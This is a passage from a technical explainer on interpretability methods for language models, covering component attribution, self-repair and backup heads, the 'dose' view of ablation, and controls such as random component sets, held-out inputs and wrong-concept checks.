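One remedy is to choose scores for their ability to predict what ablation does. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, proposed a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For each input, they ablated many random sets of components, usually 5% or 10% of the total at a time, and recorded the output. They then fitted a linear regression

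$$F(S) \approx b + \sum_{c \in S} \beta_c$$

where $S$ is the set of components left running, $b$ is a constant and $\beta_c$ is the score of component $c$. The scores reflect what each component does when various others are missing.

Shah and colleagues tested the scores on new random sets of ablated components. In an image classifier with 22,720 components, outputs predicted from the scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs when 5% of the components were ablated. Scores from ablating components one at a time gave a correlation of 0.34. The improvement took 100,000 ablations per image. Shah and colleagues also report that the method gives useful predictions for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

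The regression's scores depend on the share of components ablated during fitting. The last column shows its scores for the example when each component is independently ablated half of the time.

| Component | Attribution | Loss when removed alone | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 2.25 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3.25 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |

E now scores as high as A, and C scores highest because A is usually disabled and C compensates. If ablations were rare, the fitted scores would be close to the losses from removing each component alone. Scores fitted with 5% of components missing are therefore suited to predicting tests that remove small sets. To predict a keep-only test, which removes nearly everything, the scores would have to be fitted on ablations that also remove nearly everything. Even then, a sum of separate scores can't represent that A and E are useful only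 together.

A joint search can account for such dependence. Yan and colleagues give every component a number between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves its output alone, 1 replaces it completely, and values in between mix the original and replacement outputs. They adjust all the numbers at once by gradient descent to increase the combined effect. Two penalties keep the set small and push each number towards 0 or 1, so the result is a definite list of components.

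On one of the gender datasets, this search took 1.6 minutes for GPT-2 Medium, compared with 2.8 minutes for testing heads separately and nearly six hours for a greedy search. The sets it found had almost as much effect as those from the greedy search. Across seven models, two datasets and four set sizes, it beat the ranking of single heads in 55 of 56 comparisons.

A search that maximises the effect tends to leave out components that work against it, so the sets it finds can produce a larger effect than the intact model. For a concept direction, the same search could minimise $|1 - f(S)|$ instead.

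## Backup and opposing components

Removing an important component can do little damage if other components make up for its loss. In the example with A, B and C, A writes 6 points, but removing it lowers the total by only 3 because C compensates. Researchers call this self-repair and have found it in many language models since 2022, but they disagree about what the compensating components are doing.

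### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking their circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name to the output. To see whether they had missed any others, they ablated all three at once, and were surprised that the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. They then searched again for heads with a direct effect on the output, using path patching, which changes what a head sends only along chosen routes. They found that other heads were now copying the name, selected the eight strongest, and called them backup heads.

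Most of these heads were already doing something similar in the intact model. Four behaved much like the main heads, two attended to both names equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but did not test this.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported compensation on a larger scale. They removed whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and found that later layers made up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that some late MLPs, like Q in the previous section, erase part of what earlier layers have written.

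Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and replacing it costs only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For a probe on the raw stream, the same quantity is the total change in what later components write along the concept direction.

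Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually partial and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes later components overcorrected, and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than later heads or neurons, because the normalisation's divisor usually shrinks after a component is removed. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and every time with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes about 30%. This figure is rough because they describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair.

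More of the repair comes from neurons that normally erase part of what the head writes. The final MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens where one head mattered most, a single neuron in that MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons involved change with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. A list of backup neurons found on one set of prompts may therefore not hold on another.

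Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, which is that each layer may correct errors that remain in the answer the stream holds so far. If one head fails to copy a name, a later head can copy it instead. This explanation is supported by an experiment in which they gave the backup heads the same stream that the main heads read, and the backup heads began copying names. However, the model does not seem to compensate at all for the failure of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, which is evidence against the explanation.

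### Ranking components by growth after a removal

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) turns the way Wang and colleagues found the backups into a general method. One starts with a set $S$ of components already thought to be important. Every other component $u$ then gets the score

$$\text{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ alone})$$

where $\mathcal{E}(u \text{ alone})$ is the size of the effect of ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\mathcal{E}(u \text{ after } S)$ is the size of its effect when $S$ is already gone. The size is the variance of the change in logits across all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gives them. The subtraction keeps out components that matter equally in both conditions.

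For a probe, one could use the loss of class contrast instead. In the running example, ablating C causes a loss of 1 point in the intact model and 4 points once A is removed, so the loss grows by 3. Ablating B causes a loss of 3 points in both cases, so the growth is 0.

In GPT-2 Small, the set $S$ was the three main name-copying heads. Zeroing them lowered the model's average preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The growth score then ranked the other 141 heads, with the eight known backups as the correct answers. Its ROC-AUC was 0.941, meaning a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time. The best ordinary score, a gradient-based estimate on the intact model, reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting anything, reached 0.758.

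The ranking was less accurate at the very top, where only four of the top eight heads were known backups. The score also depended heavily on the choice of $S$. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, it averaged about 0.40, which is worse than chance. Normalisation did not explain the result. With every normalisation divisor fixed at its value in the intact model, the backups kept 81% of their growth and the score rose to 0.983.

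The direct contributions show where the compensation came from.

| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | After removing the three main heads |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads by 1.16, so about half of the compensation came from outside the known backups. The other 133 include the two heads that normally push against the right name, and if those two pushed less, that could account for much of the 1.16.

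*Conditional Co-Ablation* also tested whether the heads it selected complete a circuit, using a variant of Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. The test removes the three main heads from both the circuit and the full model and compares the resulting losses, so any initial gap in faithfulness cancels out. For a circuit without the backups, the losses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

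The simpler ranking by effect after removal did even better on this test, at 0.18, although it is much worse at finding the known backups. A circuit can therefore do well on this test without containing the right heads.

The evidence from other models is weaker, because nobody has labelled their backup heads. In eight models from six families, the researchers removed a first set of heads together with the ten heads that had the highest growth. This always did more damage than removing the first set with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7. But choosing the ten heads by an ordinary gradient-based score on the intact model worked about as well, with an average factor of 6.9. Measuring growth has a clear advantage only in the GPT-2 Small circuit.

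### Why a dormant backup can be invisible

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a proof that ordinary scores can miss a backup however accurately one measures them. Consider a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$, both with an activation of 1. Let $q$ be 1 when the main components are present and 0 when they are not. The output, which could equally be a probe score, is

$$z = z_0 + \big[q + (1 - q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

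where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$, $w$ is the effect in question and $z_0$ is everything else. The activation of $n$ does not appear in the formula at all.

In the intact model, $q$ is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $a_b$. Ablating either $b$ or $n$ changes nothing. The gradient of $z$ with respect to $a_b$ is $(1 - q)\,w$, which is 0, the same as for $n$. The two components have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score calculated from only those three numbers is the same for both.

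Removing the main components sets $q$ to 0 and the bracket to $a_b = 1$, so $b$ fully replaces what was lost. Ablating $b$ as well removes the whole effect, while ablating $n$ still does nothing. The growth score distinguishes $b$ from $n$.

The proof covers only scores computed from each component separately. Relations between components can still reveal a backup in the intact model. In GPT-2 Small, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the main heads identified the backups with a score of 0.93, without any ablation. The ranking was less useful for predicting the effect of removing the backups, but it shows that real backups can be detected in ways that the idealised $b$ need not be.

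### Compensation as standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does not need components that switch on after an ablation. In their account, some components always respond to an important component with a negative sign, opposing its effect. Removing the important component also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect of truth on the answer. They varied the activation of these core neurons and observed how later components responded.

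To put different interventions on one scale, they define a dose. Let $a$ be the core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the difference is $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its original activation and the partner's, so it carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation.

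Suppose the activations are 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -4$, so zero ablation gives $\lambda = 2 \times 3 / (-4) = -1.5$, which goes past full reversal of the neuron's signal. For the false statement, $\Delta = 4$, so zero ablation gives $\lambda = +1.5$, which strengthens the signal. Replacing the activation with 3 removes the signal on both statements, giving a dose of 0.

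The two doses from zeroing are equal and opposite, so they average out to 0 in a class contrast if later components respond linearly, but they don't cancel in a raw score on one class. Even mean ablation can give large doses on single pairs. If a pair's two activations are nearly equal, $\Delta$ is small, so a modest distance between the mean and the pair's midpoint is a large multiple of $\Delta$. Ahmad and colleagues found such doses as large as 5.1.

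#### The linear law

They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer at each dose. The units were neurons and smaller parts of attention heads and MLPs, each with a fixed output vector, which the paper calls directions. A unit's contribution is the drop in the model's preference for the right answer when the unit's activation is swapped for its value on the partner statement. They propose that this follows a straight line between doses of −1 and 1:

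$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what unit $r$ contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive $\gamma_r$ is called a relay.

One neuron in Mistral-7B has $\text{own}_r = -0.39$ and $\gamma_r = -0.40$. Its contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core carries no signal, and about 0 when the signal is reversed. Removing the core raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40, which might make it look like a backup, although it never helps the right answer in that range.

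Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of the 81 units that the core could influence follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Units whose input weights lined up better with the core's output vector also tended to respond more strongly (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82), but the weights did not predict the sign of the response.

The 68 units passed a test for a nonzero slope, which a curved response could also pass. The fitted lines predicted most of the variation at two intermediate doses left out of the fit. But interpolating between the measured points on either side gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, so the response curves slightly. Beyond a dose of −1 it flattens, and the law no longer holds. The units were also chosen because their output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not apply to the rest of the model.

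In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues changed two of the three main name-copying heads and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, including four of the known backups. One of the two heads that work against the right name responded most strongly, with a slope of −0.89 compared with −0.13 for the next strongest. Other researchers had shown that this head suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress once the main heads stop promoting "Mary".

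### Where the two accounts conflict

The accounts are closer than they sound. In the running example, C writes 1 plus half of any shortfall in A's write below 6, which makes it sound like a backup. For any write by A between 0 and 6, that is the same as

$$C = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6 - A) = 4 - \tfrac{1}{2}A$$

which describes a component that always writes 4 and opposes A by half. Removing A gives the same result under both descriptions.

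The perfectly dormant $b$ in the proof also fits the linear law. If one gradually weakens the main components, the effect of ablating $b$ is $(1 - q)\,w$, which is linear and starts from 0. So $b$ does nothing in the intact model but has a constant negative response to the main components.

A negative slope means only that a unit contributes more as the core's signal weakens, not that it works against the right answer. One part of an attention head in Mistral-7B contributes 0.22 in the intact model and 0.39 under full reversal, so it counts as a counterweight even though it helps throughout. The eight backups in GPT-2 Small together contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the main heads, so "opposition" is a poor description of their combined effect.

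The disagreement is about whether any components switch on only after enough of the signal is removed. The table compares three versions of C that all write 1 in the intact model and 4 when A is removed.

| A's write | C fills a shortfall | C always opposes A | C switches on when A falls below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 (intact) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 (removed) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

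Removing A completely can't tell them apart. Weakening A in steps would identify the switch, and strengthening A would distinguish a component that fills shortfalls from one that always opposes A. A's write probably varies between prompts, so ordinary inputs could provide some of this evidence.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* scaled the three main heads down in steps of one quarter and measured the average loss from ablating a known backup at each step. The losses were 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. They increase by almost equal amounts, as the linear law would predict, with no sign of a threshold. The paper presents this result only as evidence that backups respond gradually.

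But the figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts. Even if each head switched on at a different point on each prompt, the average could be close to a straight line. The fits by Ahmad and colleagues have the same limitation because they use averages over hundreds of pairs at each dose.

Head 6 of layer 10 shows how unsettled this is. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses it as an example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the three main heads are removed. Ahmad and colleagues changed two main heads instead of three, and measured the head's total effect instead of its direct contribution. They found no reliable slope for it, which might suggest a switch, but the slope was reliable under another version of their measurement. They also state that their results do not rule out components that activate only after an ablation.

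Researchers could test whether the backups act as switches by changing all three main heads together in many small steps and plotting each backup's response on individual prompts. A response that stays flat near the intact value and then rises sharply would indicate a switch.

The answer affects how to interpret a small loss. If C always opposes A, A's net contribution in the intact model is 3, and its attribution score of 6 overstates it. If C acts only when A fails, A contributes 6, and the loss is only 3 because C makes up the rest.

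### Compensation before a middle-layer probe

Both studies measured the answer at the model's output, where every layer after the removed component could compensate for its loss. With a probe in a middle layer, only components that run after the removed one and before the probe can compensate, so other heads in the same layer cannot.

In GPT-2 Small, all eight known backups are in the last three of the twelve layers, and two of the three main heads are in the first of those three layers. If a researcher ablated those two heads and placed a probe right after that layer's attention, none of the backups could affect the result. If the probe were two layers later, the same ablation might look much less damaging.

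A removal test that probes a middle layer therefore tends to be less affected by compensation, and the risk is greatest for components many layers before the probe. The result is also weaker evidence about behaviour, because later layers may restore the answer even when the probe score collapses. Components before the probe could also restore the answer by writing in a different direction, which the probe would miss.

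The same mathematics applies to a middle-layer probe. The proof about dormant backups needs only a number that depends on the components, and one can calculate doses for any activation and any pair of inputs. How common backups and counterweights are before such a probe is an open question, because the evidence so far comes from output logits. Late layers may well have more of both, since the output word is determined there.

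### Removing sets together and freezing later components

The most direct way to guard against self-repair is to remove suspected components together as well as one by one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports the following losses for GPT-2 Small, out of a preference of 2.57 logits.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each alone | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
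| Eight known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Judged separately, each group seems to account for little more than a tenth of the effect, but together they account for half. For random sets of the same size, the joint loss was about equal to the sum of the separate losses. Joint removal reveals compensation only if the set includes the components that compensate. Removing only the three main heads together would not have revealed it, because their joint loss is no larger than the sum of their separate losses.

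Growth scores are one way to find backup components. After removing the top-ranked components, one measures how ablating each remaining component affects the probe, compares this with the effect in the intact model, and adds the components whose effects grew most to the set. This takes about two runs over the dataset per candidate. In the running example, removing A reveals C, and removing both lowers the contrast by 7, which equals the sum of their attribution scores. There may be a second layer of backups, so the search is worth repeating with the larger set removed.

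Joint removal shows that compensation exists, but not how much each component supplies. For that, one can freeze a component, which means holding its write at the value it had in the intact model while removing something else. In the example, there are three ways to treat C once A is gone:

| Treatment of C after removing A | Class contrast |
|---|---|
| C runs normally | 7 |
| C frozen at its intact write of 1 | 4 |
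| C ablated | 3 |

Removing A causes a drop of 6 points when C is frozen (A's direct effect) and 3 points when C can respond (A's total effect). The difference of 3 points is C's compensation. Ablating C instead of freezing it makes the drop 1 point larger, because ablation also removes the 1 point C was already writing before A was removed. Freezing is therefore better for measuring compensation, and ablation is better for measuring everything C contributes once A is gone.

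If one freezes every later component before the probe and sets A's write to zero, the score must fall by A's attribution score, so that run is informative only when compared with an ordinary removal, where later components can respond. Some of them may compensate while others, which depended on A's output, write less than before, and these changes could cancel in the comparison. Freezing components in groups, or one at a time, separates them.

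In GPT-2 Small, freezing the eight known backup heads after removing the three main heads lowered the preference for the correct name by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth lowered it by 0.90, while freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice the drop caused by freezing them. Other heads probably compensated for the frozen backups.

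Ahmad and colleagues found a similar chain between the two heads that work against the right name. One of them responded irregularly to the main heads. Controlling the other opposing head along with the main ones made this response nearly linear and almost four times as steep. A compensating component can therefore look inactive because another one absorbs the signal first.

Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most, or else freezing the normalisation divisors. They recommend path patching instead of replacing a component's whole output. They point out that self-repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones often stay near the top of a ranking even after others have compensated. The components most likely to be wrongly dismissed are those near the cut-off and those with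 an unusually complete backup.

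## Controls, held-out data and rival component sets

If removing ten attention heads halves the class contrast, the result could have explanations other than the importance of those heads. Removing any ten heads might have the same effect, or the ten might matter only on the prompts a researcher used to choose them. Each comparison in this table rules out one such explanation.

| Comparison | What it rules out |
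|---|---|
| Random components, equal in number | Removing any set of that size does as much damage |
| Random components from the same layers | Every component at that depth matters |
| Components with equally large writes | Any large write matters, whatever its direction |
| Inputs not used for the ranking | The ranking fits accidents of its own data |
| A graded measure with room to move | The measure is too coarse to register the effect |
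| Other concepts or tasks | The removal damages the model in general |

### Matching the random sets

Random sets are worth testing even when an effect looks large. In the emotion study, random heads in Qwen2.5 sometimes did more damage than the chosen ones. If $k$ out of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Ten random sets can't give a p-value below 0.09, however large the effect is, while 1,000 can give 0.001.

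*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared each set of five heads with ten random sets, in models of about a billion parameters. It reports that removing a set of name-copying heads in the model OLMoE had 34 times the average effect of removing random heads. But the random sets had an average effect of −0.5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 5.1, so the ratio could easily have been very different with other random sets. When the random average is near zero, the tested set's position in the distribution of random-set effects is more informative than the ratio.

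The same paper shows a limit of matching controls by layer. When the chosen heads were mostly in the first layer, removing any five heads from that layer was destructive, because they do basic processing of the input. A set that fails to beat such controls may still be necessary, since the failure means only that the chosen heads matter no more than others in the same layer.

Whether a set of components beats random controls can depend on how the controls are matched. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared sets of 100 heads in a vision-language model with 20 random sets from the same layers, and with 20 more that also matched the chosen heads' attention. In a steering test, no chosen set clearly beat the controls matched by layer alone, but four beat all 20 controls matched by both layer and attention. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so 20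 draws give a rough estimate at best. The paper used 250 draws for two other comparisons.

How controls are matched for size also affects the comparison. According to *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one head in Gemma 4 31B had 2.8 times the effect of ablating heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times the effect of ablating heads with similarly large output weights. For a concept direction, a suitable control is a set of components whose writes are as large as those of the chosen set but point in other directions.

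Keeping no components at all is another useful control in a keep-only test. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* kept 67 heads and the late MLPs, replacing the output of every other head at the final position. Neither a random set of the same size nor an empty set did worse. The chosen heads did better in a test with resampled replacements, losing 0.28 of an intact margin of 0.55, compared with 0.65 for a random set from the same layers and 0.69 for no heads.

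### Held-out inputs and graded measures

The top of a noisy ranking tends to include components whose scores were too high by chance, so their effects usually shrink on new inputs. When the direction comes from a probe, the safest design uses separate sets of inputs for fitting the direction, ranking the components and running the tests.

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tests a transplant on held-out examples. Qwen3.6-27B reads a passage in one of 20 languages and a table that assigns symbols to four of them, then gives the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri chose layer 39 from a screen of 20 examples. Copying the residual stream at that layer from a donor prompt in another language often made the model give the symbol for the donor's language. The effect was 0.40 on the 25 examples used to select components and 0.36 on 55 new ones, so selection had not inflated it much.

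The choice of donors also adds noise. On a second task, Mazaheri paired prompts with donors in four ways. Depending on the pairing, 15 to 23 of the 42 components tested had significant effects, but only 14 did under all four. Most of those that were significant under only some pairings were single heads with tiny effects.

Mazaheri also shows how a coarse measure can hide an effect. One measure was the percentile rank of the language's name among the 248,320 tokens the model could output, which changes by only 0.0001 when the name moves from 25th place to first. By this measure, copying layer 39 had 1.1 to 2.7 times the effect of copying any component well below it. On a logarithmic scale of rank, it had 25 to 38 times the effect.

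Counting changed answers can be just as coarse. Copying only the attention output at layer 39 changed the answer to the predicted symbol in 1 of 80 pairs, compared with 29 when the whole stream was copied. But it still had some effect, shifting the margin between answers about a seventh as far as the whole stream did. Unlike probe accuracy, the probe score and the class contrast are graded measures.

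### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 Small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang combined most of these checks in one experiment. Each prompt listed four words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. Using 100 prompts, Huang ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by how much zeroing each one lowered the log probability of the correct word, then tested the ranking on another 100 prompts.

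The audit started from existing code that contained the error mentioned earlier. That code zeroes a slice of the layer's output after the heads have been mixed, so it removes a little of every head's contribution without removing any one head's completely. Across the 144 heads, the resulting effects had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

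Random controls and held-out prompts might not expose this error, because zeroing a particular slice can have a large, repeatable effect of its own. Testing the code directly is more reliable. Huang's tests confirm that the corrected code zeroes the chosen head's output before mixing and leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged.

Accuracy would have been a poor measure here because the model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the sums that Huang used as a comparison task. Log probability could still change on both tasks.

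With the corrected code, the top five heads had an average effect of 0.412 on new prompts, so zeroing one of them typically cut the right word's probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets and 0.051 for 1,000 sets matched by layer. None of these sets reached 0.412, so p = 0.001 for both comparisons. The order of the heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974).

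Whether the heads matter for copying in particular is less clear. Huang measured specificity as the effect on copying minus the effect on sums.

| Model and run | Specificity of the top five heads | p against random heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 200 prompts per task | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 Small, 500 prompts per task | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 prompts per task | 0.492 | 0.001 |

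In the first run, intervening on the five heads therefore also lowered the model's performance on sums by about 0.27, two-thirds of the effect on copying. Huang committed in advance to doing a single larger run and reporting the result whatever it was. In that run, the heads still beat both kinds of random set, but the evidence for specificity weakened. Huang concludes that the heads have a real effect on copying, but the evidence does not establish a specific role in GPT-2 Small.

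Sums are a weak comparison because the model never gets them right, so a change in log probability there may only reflect how readily it outputs numbers. A task the model can do would be a better test.

Huang also averaged the effects of zeroing heads one at a time and did not remove the five together, so the audit tests the ranking of individual heads rather than the five as a set. Three of the five are in the first layer, where removing several heads at once may be destructive regardless of which heads are chosen.

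### Ranking and testing with the same score

If a researcher ranks components by how much they write along a concept direction and the probe score falls when the top ones are removed, part of that fall is arithmetic, because deleting a term from a sum removes that term's contribution.

A chosen set of components can beat random sets on held-out prompts even when the direction represents no concept. If a researcher uses a random vector as the direction, some components will write more along it than others, and mostly the same ones will do so on new prompts. Removing them will usually lower the score along that vector more than removing random components does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several methods, including probing and causal analysis, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Running the whole procedure on such a network, or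 with shuffled concept labels, is therefore a useful check.

The difference between the loss predicted from the attribution scores and the actual loss is the part of the result that doesn't follow from arithmetic. For A and B in the running example, this difference is the 3 points that C compensates for.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini) answers a similar objection. The score of a head is

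$$\text{score} = \Phi^{+} - \Phi^{-}$$

where $\Phi^{+}$ is what the head adds to the right answer's logit by reading the relevant passage. $\Phi^{-}$ is what it adds by reading the rest of the text, scaled to a stretch as long as the passage. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.401 to 0. Ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

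Ablating the heads with the most negative scores did no more harm than ablating random heads. Their contributions are as large but come mainly from the rest of the text, so if arithmetic explained this collapse, ablating them should have caused one too.

This is a good reply, but it has two weaknesses. First, a head can also get a negative score by writing against the right answer when it reads the passage, and removing such a head should help the model. Second, the ablation replaced each head's query, the vector that determines where the head attends, with an average instead of deleting what the head wrote. A head that gathers similar information from all over the text may write much the same thing with an average query, so the ablation may have changed the control heads less than the top-ranked ones.

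The reply applies only partly to probes, because it depends on judging the heads by something other than the score used to select them, here the wording of the answers. When the outcome is the probe score itself, removing either of two sets of heads with equal contributions directly lowers the score by the same amount, wherever those contributions came from. The control could then reveal differences in how other components react, but it would not eliminate the direct drop, which follows arithmetically from the heads' contributions.

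A researcher could use the same reply by ranking components by the probe and judging them by the model's behaviour. Effects on the probe and on behaviour can differ a lot. In Mazaheri's study, three kinds of transplant at layer 39 moved the language readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. A set of components with no effect on behaviour may still explain why the probe works, but that claim rests largely on the exact split.

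### Other concepts and other tasks

Removing components might lower the scores for sentiment and formality as much as it lowers the toxicity score. A wrong-concept control checks for this by measuring those scores too. For example, Karvonen and colleagues' test compares the loss for one class's probe with the losses for other classes' probes.

Mazaheri applied the idea to directions. Each language's direction was one that, on average, raises the score of that language's name. Before copying the donor's activation at layer 39, Mazaheri removed the part along one of several directions and measured how much less often the model gave the donor's symbol. The table gives the range over three pairings of prompts and donors.

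| Removed from the copied activation | Fall in how often the model gave the donor's symbol (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Donor language's direction | 11.3 to 19.3 |
| The same direction without the part it shares with the other 19 | 12.7 to 21.3 |
| Random direction, scaled to remove the same amount | −1.3 to 0.7 |
| Other languages' directions, average | −1.7 to 1.5 |
| Other languages' directions, largest effect | 1.4 to 4.2 |

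The second row matters because the language directions overlap, with an average cosine similarity of 0.50. An activation that lies 10 units along the Spanish direction scores about 5 on the French one, even if it contains nothing specific to French. Removing the Spanish direction therefore also removes much of what a French probe would detect. The effect persisted when Mazaheri used only the part of the direction that the other languages don't share.

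That row also shows that the amount of activation removed does not explain why removing another language's direction had a smaller effect than removing the donor's. Removing the other language's direction took away 9.6 units, against 13.6 for the donor's, but removing only the unshared part of the donor's direction took away 9.5 units and still had the full effect.

Removing the donor's direction left at least half of the transplant's effect intact, so something else in the activation also carries the language. Mazaheri did not identify it. A direction can pass every wrong-concept control and still carry less than half of the effect.

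The same overlap affects tests of components. If the toxicity and anger directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing writes that lie along the toxicity direction lowers the anger score by half as much through geometry alone. One can instead measure the result along

$$d' = \frac{d - Pd}{\lVert d - Pd \rVert}$$

where $Pd$ is the part of $d$ that the rival directions can jointly reproduce. If little of $d$ is left, $d'$ may be mostly noise, so the length of $d - Pd$ is worth reporting.

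Other tasks serve a similar purpose when the outcome is behaviour. Gema and colleagues compare relative losses, which makes tasks with different baselines easier to compare:

$$\text{dissociation} = \frac{R_0 - R}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P}{P_0}$$

Here $R$ is performance on retrieval, $P$ is average performance on tasks that don't require reading a long text, and the subscript 0 marks the intact model. The score is 1 if ablation destroys retrieval and doesn't affect the other tasks. Ablating the top-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B came close to this pattern. It ended retrieval but left factual recall and simple arithmetic at their usual levels. It also cut accuracy on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several facts from a text, from 0.55 to 0.08.

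### Why beating random sets is easy

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt to turn such comparisons into formal tests. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on an input is statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
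- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit does more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researchers added at random.

The researchers knew two of the circuits in advance, from transformers compiled from programs, and both passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuit for the sentences about Mary and John and one for comparing years failed all three.

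Passing the first two tests means only that they detected no difference or dependence, which is more likely with few examples. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real failure. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass.

Their other two tests compare the circuit with random ones, and the researcher sets the difficulty by choosing their size. The name circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, which is a much harder comparison than random circuits of equal size. In the removal test, when ablation used values from altered prompts, removing the name circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit by removal alone.

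Random sets of equal size are often a very weak control. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that copy a word from earlier in a list. They found 75 circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models, five word-frequency groups and three independent samples of prompts. Every circuit beat all 100 random sets with the same number of connections.

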